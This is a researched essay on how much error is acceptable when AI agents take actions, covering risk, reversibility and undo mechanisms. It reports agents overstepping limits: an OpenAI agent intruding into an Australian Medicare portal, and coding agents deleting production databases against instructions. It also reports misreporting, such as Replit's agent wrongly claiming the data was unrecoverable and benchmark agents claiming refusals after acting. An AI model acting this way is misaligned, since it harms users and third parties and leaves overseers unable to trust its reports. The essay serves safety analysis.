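# How much error is acceptable when AI systems take actions

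## What changes when an AI system acts

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Most agents run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Agents make mistakes, and whoever uses one has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable, and which kinds. Engineers have long faced that question with aircraft, power stations and stock exchanges. It is newer and less settled for AI agents, partly because most early experience with language models came from chatbots, where a wrong answer usually wasted a little of someone's time. People tolerate a chatbot that gets one answer in a hundred wrong, but not an agent that sends one payment in a hundred to the wrong account, even when both run on the same model.

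*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how these systems fail, gives a fuller definition. An agentic system receives a broad goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, carries those out by calling tools or other programs, looks at the results, revises its plan, and repeats the process until it reaches the goal or some stopping condition. The definition also includes the important condition that people check on the system far less often than it acts.

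### From text to action

An action is a step by an agent that changes something outside the agent. In software, it is usually a tool call. The developer gives the model a list of tools with a short description of each. One tool might look up an order, another issue a refund, and another close an account. When the model's output names a tool and includes the details it needs, such as a customer number or an amount, an ordinary program runs the tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then produces more output, and the process can repeat.

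An AI model produces text whether it is advising or acting, but when it acts, a program carries out that text as a command, where a person would have taken it as a suggestion. An article on IET EngX, the online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes four ascending levels: suggest, draft, route to somebody for approval, and execute. Drafting an email and sending it may take the model the same effort, but the email reaches the recipient only at the last level. A call that only looks something up changes nothing outside the agent and does not count as an action, though the distinction is less clear than it seems, since looking in the wrong place can also do harm.

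Suppose a company runs a support agent that handles 1,000 customer requests a day and takes 20 actions on each, or 20,000 actions a day. Of these, 200 permanently delete an account or file at a customer's request. Each action, including each deletion, has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

An agent that takes 20,000 actions a day and gets 99.9% of them right still makes 20 errors on an average day. These include, on average, one wrong deletion every five days, or 73 a year. The same agent's error rate can be given as 0.1% per action, about 2% per request (if errors are independent of one another), or 20 errors per day.

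Error rates don't measure how much harm each error does. Risk, in its simplest definition, is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose an ordinary wrong action, such as mislabeling a ticket, costs the company $5 to fix, and a wrong permanent deletion costs $5,000. The 19,800 ordinary actions then carry an expected loss of 19,800 × 0.001 × $5 = $99 a day, and the 200 deletions carry 200 × 0.001 × $5,000 = $1,000 a day. Deletions are one in a hundred actions but account for roughly nine-tenths of the risk, although the error rate is the same for both kinds of action. IET EngX makes the general point that, for a system that is right 97% of the time, whether the remaining 3% is acceptable depends on what happens when the system is wrong.

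Multiplying probability by severity gives a useful summary, but it makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million equal to a certain loss of $1,000. A large insurer can treat the two as equal, but a small firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 million should not, and needs to consider the size of the worst case separately from the average.

### What drops out

A chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only if someone believes it and acts on it. Syed and colleagues argue that people can usually check and correct a false statement, whereas an agent working in a financial account or a hospital's systems may turn the same underlying error into an action that is hard to reverse. They offer this as a premise and do not measure how often people check, and many people copy a chatbot's answer without checking it. Text alone can also do harm if it persuades someone to make a bad decision.

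Still, a person reading the model's output might catch an error without a separate review step. Readers also have information that the model lacks. A customer who reads that her account has been inactive for two years knows this is wrong if she logged in yesterday. If the support agent deletes the account without sending her that message, she can't point out the error until she next tries to log in, if at all.

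Human readers also take time to act, which helps catch errors. Minutes or days may pass between a draft and the moment somebody acts on it, and in that time a colleague may object or a second email may arrive. A tool call can finish in a fraction of a second, and the agent then moves to its next step, taking the last result as given. If the support agent picks up the wrong customer number at its third action, it may perform the remaining seventeen flawlessly on the wrong account, and each of those would look correct if checked alone.

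This makes trouble for testing. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, mapped 262 papers on how to validate agentic systems and set out where the habits of ordinary software testing stop working:

- The same test can give different results on different runs, because the model's output varies and so does the plan that follows from it.
- Failures often arise from the way planner, memory and tools combine, when each part has passed its own test.
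- A goal such as "escalate appropriately" does not translate into a list of correct outputs.
- The agent's surroundings (outside services, changing data, the people who reply to it) do not hold still the way a test bench does.
- Behaviour can drift after release, so a pass on launch day ages.

They conclude that tests should cover the whole sequence of steps in its setting. The research is still incomplete. Of the 262 papers, 105 concern how agents behave on tasks and only 14 concern validity over time. A single reviewer screened the papers, and these counts don't measure their quality.

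Of the safeguards lost when an AI system acts, the limit on how often an error is repeated is the easiest to overlook. A human clerk who is mistaken about which accounts count as abandoned works slowly enough that she closes only a few before a customer complains or a colleague notices. IET EngX observes that one wrong decision is noise, while the same wrong decision across 5,000 support tickets is an incident. A hundred copies of one model with the same instructions are also likely to share the same misconceptions, whereas a hundred clerks would tend to have different ones.

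An average hides this. The support agent could average 0.2 wrong deletions a day in two very different ways. The errors could come singly, with one customer losing an account every five days. Or the agent could delete correctly for 999 days and then work from a wrong rule on the thousandth, so that all 200 of that day's deletions are wrong (200 ÷ 1,000 = 0.2). A support team can handle the first pattern with an apology and a voucher. The second would probably be reported in the newspapers, and the operator would have seen no errors in the 999 days before it.

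### Software, finance and the physical world

The loss of the reader, the delay and the natural speed limit matters more in some deployments than in others. Syed and colleagues propose sorting deployments into tiers by consequence. The top tier, for irreversible harm, includes healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems. The next, for significant but recoverable harm, includes code deployment and the management of financial accounts. This is a sensible first sort, but a sector is a broad category. The support agent would fall somewhere in the middle, even though 1% of its actions are permanent. It seems more useful to ask how long an error takes to do harm, how soon anyone notices, whether anyone can undo it, what limits the loss, and who bears it. The entries below are typical, and each has exceptions.

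| | Software | Finance | Physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from error to harm | Often under a second, though a lost file may hurt only when somebody needs it | Under a second on an exchange; longer for a purchase that has yet to ship | A fraction of a second to a few seconds for a moving vehicle |
| How soon people notice | Anywhere from minutes to months; nothing need look broken | Quickly if somebody watches positions or balances, otherwise at the next reconciliation | Usually at once, because a collision is visible, although the machine's own sensors may misread it |
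| Whether they can undo it | Often, if a copy exists; nobody can take back a disclosure | A firm can offset a trade at the current price, and a bank can reverse some payments; a cryptocurrency transfer normally stands | Owners can repair property; injuries may be permanent |
| What caps the loss | The agent's permissions and the data within its reach | The balance, the credit line, and limits on each order | Speed, weight, and how many machines run the same software |
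| Who bears it | The system's owner and the people whose data it holds | The account holder or the trading firm, and to some extent others in the market | Often bystanders, who never agreed to take part |

### An error of scope on a Medicare portal

People tend to remember software accidents in which a coding agent deletes a live database. In a June 2026 case, nothing broke, and nobody outside the developer knew about it for months.

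Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, describes an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June, it turned to the statistics portal that the agency Services Australia runs for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Without an account or password, it found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It used this access to read parts of internal program files and settings, get a list of files, and create a small test file and read it back.

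OpenAI told the agency that its own review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or that it deleted data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in September that the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, while investigations continued (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

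The task was harmless, but the agent went outside its scope to get the answer. A test that scored only the accuracy of its final answer would not have detected this error. The case also shows why "it only reads" is weak reassurance. Most of the agent's actions on the server were reads, but non-public files still left the control of the agency that held them.

The intrusion lasted about an hour at most, but OpenAI and the Australian government took much longer to notice it. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, the company emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability was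 real. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the national cyber-security bodies heard about it nine days after the email. Albanese complained of OpenAI's delay, and also said that the investigation would examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the breach. A sceptical human researcher would have stopped at the login page, but neither party's monitoring stopped the intrusion there.

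The target probably kept the loss small, because a statistics server holds less sensitive information than a claims database. A government that had no part in the agent's task had to respond with overnight analysis, a taskforce and a rapid review across agencies.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Finance has a longer record of automated systems that act faster than people can follow, and the standard case predates AI agents. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a fault in a conventional program that used no machine learning. The US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the events in detail. Its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is still one of the clearest accounts of one mistake repeating without limit.

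The program was a router. It took a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function relied on a counter to stop it once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest the old function. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers, and this code reused a flag that had once switched on the old function. A technician missed one of the servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation.

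When the market opened, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and triggered the old function. Without its counter, the function could not detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 executions a second. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading in that period.

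Knight had warnings and people watching. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and named the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not generally read them. At the market open, senior people saw a large position building up in a particular account. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen lagged when volumes were high and did not display limits, so the viewer had to know them by heart. The technology team tried to repair the fault on the live system while orders kept flowing. In one attempt, it removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked properly, and those servers then developed the same fault as the eighth.

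The SEC pointed out that having a second person review the installation could have prevented all this. But its order was just as critical of Knight's habit of fixing only the last problem. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks kept quoting prices from test data after a weekend drill. Knight tightened the controls on that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

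Knight bore most of the loss, but its error also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading volume, so other investors traded at prices the error had helped set. Some benefited and others did not. Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) announced the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

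### What trading rules limit

That rule, 15c3-5, was already in force, and Knight failed to meet it. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the rule requires brokers to have controls that reject an order if it would take the customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep the financial controls under its own direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. The rule does not explicitly require an off switch, but the SEC in effect read the capital thresholds as requiring one. It held that Knight broke the rule by failing to link those thresholds to order entry in a way that would stop the firm from sending orders once it crossed them.

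Under a regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2016, an investment firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue, an ability known as "kill functionality". Automatic controls must check each order against limits on price, value and volume before it goes out, and must cap the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Firms must test once a year that these controls work under twice the heaviest message traffic of the past six months.

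The throttle is the provision most relevant to what happened at Knight. The kill function would have helped less than its name suggests, because it cancels only orders that have not yet traded, and millions of Knight's orders had traded by the time anyone understood the problem. The effect of such rules also depends on who enforces them. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, set out common expectations on algorithmic trading in a briefing for national supervisors because practice had diverged, including on pre-trade controls (ESMA, 2026). The briefing also touches on the growing use of AI in trading.

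The order limits in these rules cap amounts, rates and repeats, regardless of how often the algorithm is right. They work whether the cause of a failure is a bad forecast, a forgotten server or something nobody has thought of. This makes them very useful for systems whose failures are hard to predict, and the advantage carries over fairly directly to AI agents.

The lesson from Knight only partly applies here. Knight's fault was noticeable because it produced an absurd volume of activity. If the support agent has a cap of 300 deletions a day and makes its usual 200 while working from a wrong rule, the cap never trips, even though all 200 are wrong. A volume limit bounds the harm on the worst day, but making that day rarer requires a person or a system to check the content of the actions.

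### When an AI agent sends the money

Few cases of AI agents misdirecting money have been documented so far. In the best known, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an experimental agent named Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000 in February 2026 and told it to turn the money into $1 million. Strangers then created a joke token named after the agent, and the agent received 5% of the supply as a gift, according to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog. An X user told the agent that his uncle needed treatment for tetanus and asked for 4 SOL, a modest sum in another cryptocurrency. The agent sent him all of its joke tokens.

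Reports differ on how much the tokens were worth. ForkLog gives about $250,000, while The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) gives $441,000. Neither says much about what a seller could have got for 5% of a joke token all at once. The Bitcoin Street Journal attributes the transfer to a session crash, after which the agent lost its record of what it already owned and mistook its whole balance for a recent purchase. The sourcing is thin and the explanation may be wrong. If it is right, the agent was prepared to give away a small sum but was mistaken about its own balance, which has little to do with gullibility. Nothing limited the loss except the amount in the wallet.

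Ordinary bank customers are a more important group, but there is less to report about them so far. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* relays an Axios report that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley are acting to protect customers from agents that enter accounts and seem to do more than their users asked. The article more or less concedes that its title overstates the evidence, since the reports establish no financial losses. Many customers may have shared their login details willingly, which makes it hard to say afterwards what the agent had permission to do.

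If an AI agent causes a loss, a person or a company has to absorb it, because existing US law cannot hold the agent legally responsible, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains. It is unclear who would bear the loss, and Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) describes the legal protection for people whose agents make a bad purchase as murky. Who bears the loss matters to how much error is acceptable, because a developer who bears none of it has less reason to pay for an error rate as low as the customer would like.

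### Stopping a machine that is moving

Every control so far responds to doubt by rejecting orders, cancelling them or switching the system off, which assumes that stopping is safe. This is mostly true in finance, but even there a firm that stops trading may leave large positions with nobody managing them. The European Commission therefore requires firms to be able to shut down a trading algorithm without creating disorderly market conditions.

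Stopping is often unsafe for physical machines. A program can generally halt between two tool calls without changing anything. A car at motorway speed has momentum and other cars behind it, so braking hard in the fast lane may cause a crash. A robot arm that cuts its own power may drop what it is holding. Engineers of self-driving vehicles therefore program a fallback, a manoeuvre meant to bring the car to a state of low risk when something has gone wrong. The fallback is itself a sequence of actions, and the car chooses it using the same sensors and software that may just have failed.

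On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. But its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, for which the programmed response was to clear the traffic lane and pull over, so the taxi drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) with the woman underneath. Later that month California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responds after a crash.

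Pulling over is reasonable after a minor knock, and a taxi that sits in a live lane can block an ambulance. So neither "if unsure, stay put" nor "if unsure, move aside" would have been safe in every case. The safe choice depended on where the pedestrian was, and the car's system had the wrong location. For a machine in motion, doing nothing is another option with its own probability and severity of harm, and the designer has to estimate both.

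Stopping can sometimes cause harm in software too. If the support agent is moving a customer's records to a new system and halts after deleting the old copy but before writing the new one, the data is lost.

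## Reversible and irreversible actions

Suppose a company's records are lost when an AI agent's attempt to move them is halted. An engineer can restore them in an hour if the company has a backup, but otherwise the loss is permanent. The agent did the same thing in both cases, so nobody can tell from an action alone whether it is reversible.

An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects with acceptable effort within the recovery window, the period after the action when undoing it is still possible. Otherwise it is irreversible. The effort and the window can both change while the action stays the same. Restoring a deleted account might take twenty minutes on the first day and a week once only an old, incomplete backup remains. It becomes impossible after the last backup expires. Someone also has to notice the error in time. OpenAI took 54 days to document its agent's intrusion into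 the Medicare portal, and a recovery window of a few days would have closed long before then.

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, gives the looser definition used in classical AI planning: an action is reversible if some sequence of further steps restores the starting state. This definition doesn't specify who can carry out the steps, what resources they need or how much time they have. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three stricter conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition.

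Many useful remedies fall short of exact restoration, so they sort tool calls into five classes. The examples here come from the support agent.

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside | Looking up an order |
| R1, restorable | The actor writes back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Changing an internal label on a ticket |
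| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Booking a courier, which the company can cancel for a fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing an account that only an engineer can reopen |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | Emailing one customer's address to another |

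### Reversibility and severity

How severe an error is and whether it can be reversed are separate questions. If an AI support agent misspells a customer's name in an email, nobody can recall the message once she has read it, but the error does little harm. If the agent switches off the company's payment page, an engineer can switch it back on in seconds, but the company may lose thousands of dollars for each minute it is down.

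The sales lost in those minutes don't come back, so in a strict sense no action is fully reversible. It is more useful to say that the engineer has reversed the change to the page, and to count the lost sales as part of the severity. The expected cost of an error is then

h + q × c + (1 − q) × S

where h is the harm done before anyone can act, q is the probability that someone undoes the error in time, c is the cost of undoing it, and S is the lasting harm if nobody does.

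A permanent wrong deletion by the support agent costs $5,000. Suppose the company keeps deleted accounts for 48 hours, 60% of the affected customers complain within that time, and each restoration costs $50. Leaving h aside, a wrong deletion now costs 0.6 × $50 + 0.4 × $5,000 = $2,030 on average. At 0.2 wrong deletions a day, the expected daily loss falls from $1,000 to $406, although the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

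### Hard cases

Deleting a message from a server does not make the person who read it forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the stored copy. When an action only notifies people incidentally, as when an agent moves a meeting and the calendar alerts the guests, they class it by how easily the agent can reverse it. This is convenient, but a stricter reader could reasonably disagree, since the guests have still learned something.

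A payment to a stranger fails the test of reversibility because the sender can't get the money back without the recipient's help. The same payment would be compensable if it went to a shop with a refund policy, and reversible for a day if a bank held the money that long. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) makes a similar distinction, classing a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee as compensable and a settled payment as irreversible.

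Undoing an action by restoring the starting state can destroy work that other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, added a later edit to another paragraph as if by a colleague, then tried three ways of undoing the agent's change. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A rule that restored the file only if nobody else had changed it left both edits in place, including the agent's mistake. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both later versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merge also stopped and left the decision to a person.

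The same problem arose in a database. Dropping a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also erased a row that someone had added later. Undoing a mistaken action therefore has to mean removing its effects while keeping the legitimate changes others have made since. Even that doesn't help a customer who has already taken a day off work because of a wrong delivery date.

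Many small steps can be hard to reverse together even if each is easy to reverse alone. Suppose an agent moves 10,000 files into the wrong folders and keeps no list. A person can put one file back in a minute, but putting them all back would take about 167 hours, which is longer than a 48-hour recovery window. Small steps can also combine into a disclosure. An agent might read a customer's file and then open a web address that contains some of what it read. Each step looks like a harmless read, but the website's owner now has the data. Waghmare and Sufi's software addresses this by raising to R4 any call that could send data out once the agent has read data in the same session, unless the operator has approved the destination.

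### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes and runs software for its users. On 18 July 2025 he posted that the agent had deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. It was the production database, the one in live use.

When Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back, the agent answered that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version, according to the posts that LatestLY reproduces. Later that day he wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, and that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, describes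 rollback as including database changes.

Some reports still give the earlier version, which Lemkin corrected in a later post. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* says Lemkin had no way to roll back, although it also quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had backups and a one-click restore.

The agent's second mistake could easily have done more harm than the first, because a user who believed its answer might have abandoned the data or overwritten it by starting again. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and announced better rollback, automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. By the end of October, Replit (2025) was also keeping deleted databases for seven days, though users had to ask its support staff to restore them.

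### PocketOS and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms and similar businesses, and it kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. Crane, the company's founder, described the incident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

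The agent decided to fix a mismatch between credentials by deleting a volume, the unit in which Railway stores a customer's data. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Someone at PocketOS had created that token to manage web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent then sent one command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the provider instructions. The command took nine seconds to delete the production database and, as far as Crane could see, all its recent backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

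When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model produces such explanations after it acts, and they may not describe the real cause, but this one fits the events. The agent's instructions also prohibited running destructive commands unless the user asked.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data missing from the backup, and he wrote that three months of reservations were gone.

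PocketOS recovered the data that an AI coding agent had deleted. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, states that the provider has recovered the database and that "the customer is back up with all their data". Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery. Confusion about the loss persists because Crane's post, written before the recovery, spread widely. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents with a machine-written summary, still lists "significant data loss".

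Abdelwahab explains that the API call also hid the ordinary backups, so they looked unavailable. Railway separately keeps offsite copies for disasters such as a fire at a data centre. He doesn't say outright which copy Railway used. Railway could reverse the deletion, but Crane could not, because he had no way to reach a recent copy. Restoring the data could not undo Saturday's disruption to the rental firms.

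### What decides whether an action is reversible

A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that deleted the same volume through the API had no such period.

Eleven days before the agent's mistake, another Railway customer, antjanlaban, made a similar one, deleting the wrong volume through the API, and asked for help in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. The thread later closed automatically. Yet Abdelwahab states that Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer. Either the employee did not know these might help, or Railway did not use them for an ordinary support request. Crane's case had attracted a great deal of attention on X, which may have made an expensive recovery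 acceptable.

Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that it would also delay deletions through the API by 48 hours. The delay made the same mistake much less serious without any improvement in the agent.

An agent can't tell from a tool's name whether an action is reversible. It needs to know what the provider keeps, for how long, and which routes bypass the safeguards. Replit's agent mistook a recoverable loss for a permanent one, and PocketOS's agent was wrong about which data its command would affect. An agent may also be wrong about whether it has acted. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, found that some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused.

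Labels on tools help only a little in judging whether an action can be reversed. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, developers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but these labels do not include how to undo a call or how long that remains possible. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the developers' labels for 481 tools into their own classes, the results differed from their own draft labels for 118 of them.

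Their labels are not definitive either. They drafted the labels with AI assistance, and when one of the two reviewed a sample of 148, also with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and rated 67 of the actions as harder to undo than labeled. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Technical details can matter too. In the versions of Chromium and Firefox that they tested, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box, but in Safari it did not. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

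### How to build an undo

Developers have four main ways of making an action reversible, and each fails under different conditions.

**Delayed deletion** hides the data at once and destroys it later. It is inexpensive and doesn't rely on the agent's judgement. It fails when the delay is shorter than the time people take to notice the mistake, or when data can be deleted by a route that skips the delay, as it could through Railway's API. If the support agent's company kept deleted accounts for 30 days and 95% of affected customers complained in that time, the expected daily loss from wrong deletions would fall from $406 to about $60. The delay is a drawback when the deletion was right, because a customer who asked the company to erase her data may have wanted it gone that day.

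Snapshots, which are saved copies of a whole system at one moment, can undo errors that nobody foresaw, because restoring one doesn't require knowing what went wrong. A snapshot has to be stored where the command that damages the system can't reach it, and according to Crane, PocketOS's recent snapshots were not. Restoring a snapshot also removes the good changes made since it was taken. Replit's documentation warns that a rollback affects the entire development environment, including the user's own edits.

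Restoring an agent from a snapshot can also leave its memory inconsistent with what has happened in the world. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves an agent's whole long-term memory after every change and can return to an earlier version, but it does not attempt to undo effects on outside services. If the support agent sends a refund and the operator then restores its memory to a version saved an hour before, the agent has no record of the refund and may send another. Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a system that keeps a separate log of irreversible effects to restrict what a restored agent tries again.

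**Staged execution** collects the agent's changes in a draft, and nothing takes effect until someone releases them. On Railway, a user can remove a database from a project, review the list of changes, and discard the removal before deploying the rest. This protects the user only until the release and, like approval before deletion, relies on someone reviewing the changes. It also doesn't work for tasks where the agent needs a real reply to one message before it can write the next.

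A **compensating transaction** undoes a completed step by offsetting its effects. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the pattern for databases in 1987 and used the term "saga" for a chain of steps that each have their own compensation. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations for the third, second and first, in that order.

Suppose the support agent replaces a faulty product by reserving a new one, charging a delivery fee, booking a courier and deleting the old order. If the courier booking fails, the agent refunds the fee and cancels the reservation. The deletion can't be undone, so it should come after every step that might fail. Putting irreversible steps last has no downside here, and waiting before such a step can itself be useful.

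Compensating for an action rarely undoes it exactly. Sending a correction doesn't remove the wrong email, and cancelling a booking may incur a fee. The compensating step may also fail, or do less than documented. Waghmare and Sufi tested a documented way of undoing a commit, a saved change, in the version-control program Git. It worked for ordinary commits, but when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

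### Measuring reversibility

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, began to measure reversibility before language-model agents existed. They wanted an agent to avoid needless damage without anyone having to list every kind of damage in advance.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) use R(x; y) to measure how easily an agent can get from state x to state y. In the simplest version, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y, over all the ways the agent could behave. In another version, R shrinks with each step needed to get there. An obvious penalty for an action is 1 − R(current state; earlier state), which is 0 if the agent can certainly get back and 1 if it can't.

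This penalty has a serious flaw. An agent that has broken one vase already pays the maximum, so breaking ninety-nine more costs it nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore count how many possible states the action has put out of reach:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states s, and the baseline is the state used for comparison. For example, three vases, each whole or broken, have eight possible states. With all three whole, the agent can reach all eight states, since it can break any vase. Once it has broken one, it can reach only four, and the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. With all three broken, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 7/8. The simple penalty would be 1 in both cases.

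The agent's behavior also depends on the baseline it compares the world with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it should leave alone. In one test, the agent took a dish off a sushi conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent had never acted, it may undo the good it has done. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt and then put the vase back to break. Krakovna and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the immediate and later effects of each action with those of doing nothing at that one step.

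They tested this in gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares, where it did well. They noted that the exact calculation is impractical in anything more complex, because it needs the reachability of every state from every other. Doing nothing can also be a bad standard of comparison, since a car on a winding road would crash. And the formula measures how many options an action removes, so it counts a vase and a passport equally unless someone assigns weights.

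*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) adds time to the definition. It defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability, over all the ways the agent could behave, of returning to the earlier state within K steps. K is much like a recovery window. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, pushing a box against a wall can look final even when the player can undo it in at least 17 moves. That push is reversible for K = 20 but irreversible for K = 10.

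Whether an action can be undone is usually hard to calculate exactly, but a program can learn to estimate it from the order of events. The program receives pairs of moments from the agent's past in shuffled order and predicts which came first. If two situations occur in either order about equally often, the agent can probably get from each one to the other. If one always comes first, as whole eggs come before omelettes, something irreversible probably happens between them.

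One method uses an estimate of how reversible each action is to penalise the agent for steps that seem hard to reverse. A second method rejects any action that scores below a threshold and draws another. In a small world where walking on grass spoils it for good, an agent using the second method reached its goal without spoiling any grass during training, though it learned more slowly. The second method also kept a pole balanced on a moving cart for as long as the test ran, up to 50,000 steps, even though the actions it filtered were random.

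If the threshold is too low, irreversible actions get through, and if it is too high, the agent can't learn its task. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that one threshold rarely suits every situation, and that a fixed time window misses actions that the agent could reverse by a longer route. It proposes keeping a running estimate of how often the agent returns, and adding an explicit rollback step.

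A bigger obstacle for office agents is that this kind of learning requires a lot of experience, including with irreversible actions. An agent can spoil simulated grass thousands of times, but a company would not want its agent to learn which deletions are permanent by repeatedly deleting things.

### Undo for language-model agents

*GoEX* (2024) proposed that people judge an agent's actions after they have run, an approach it calls "post-facto LLM validation". Its reasoning is that code and planned calls are hard to check beforehand, whereas users can often tell from the result whether they got what they wanted. The approach depends on an undo function and on limits to the damage the agent can do before the user reviews the result. It is attractive for files and drafts but doesn't help once a secret has been disclosed.

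Developers have since built several systems that try to ensure an AI agent's actions can be undone. SagaLLM (2025) applies the saga pattern to language models, which write the compensating steps when they plan the work. STRATUS (2026) uses a separate undo agent that keeps a stack of past actions and reverses them if a measure of severity gets worse. AgentRewind (2026) restores both the agent's context and its surroundings, and keeps notes from the failed attempt so that the agent can avoid repeating it. POLAR, as Waghmare and Sufi describe it, searches for a sequence that would undo an action before the call is made, and blocks the action if its reversibility score is too low.

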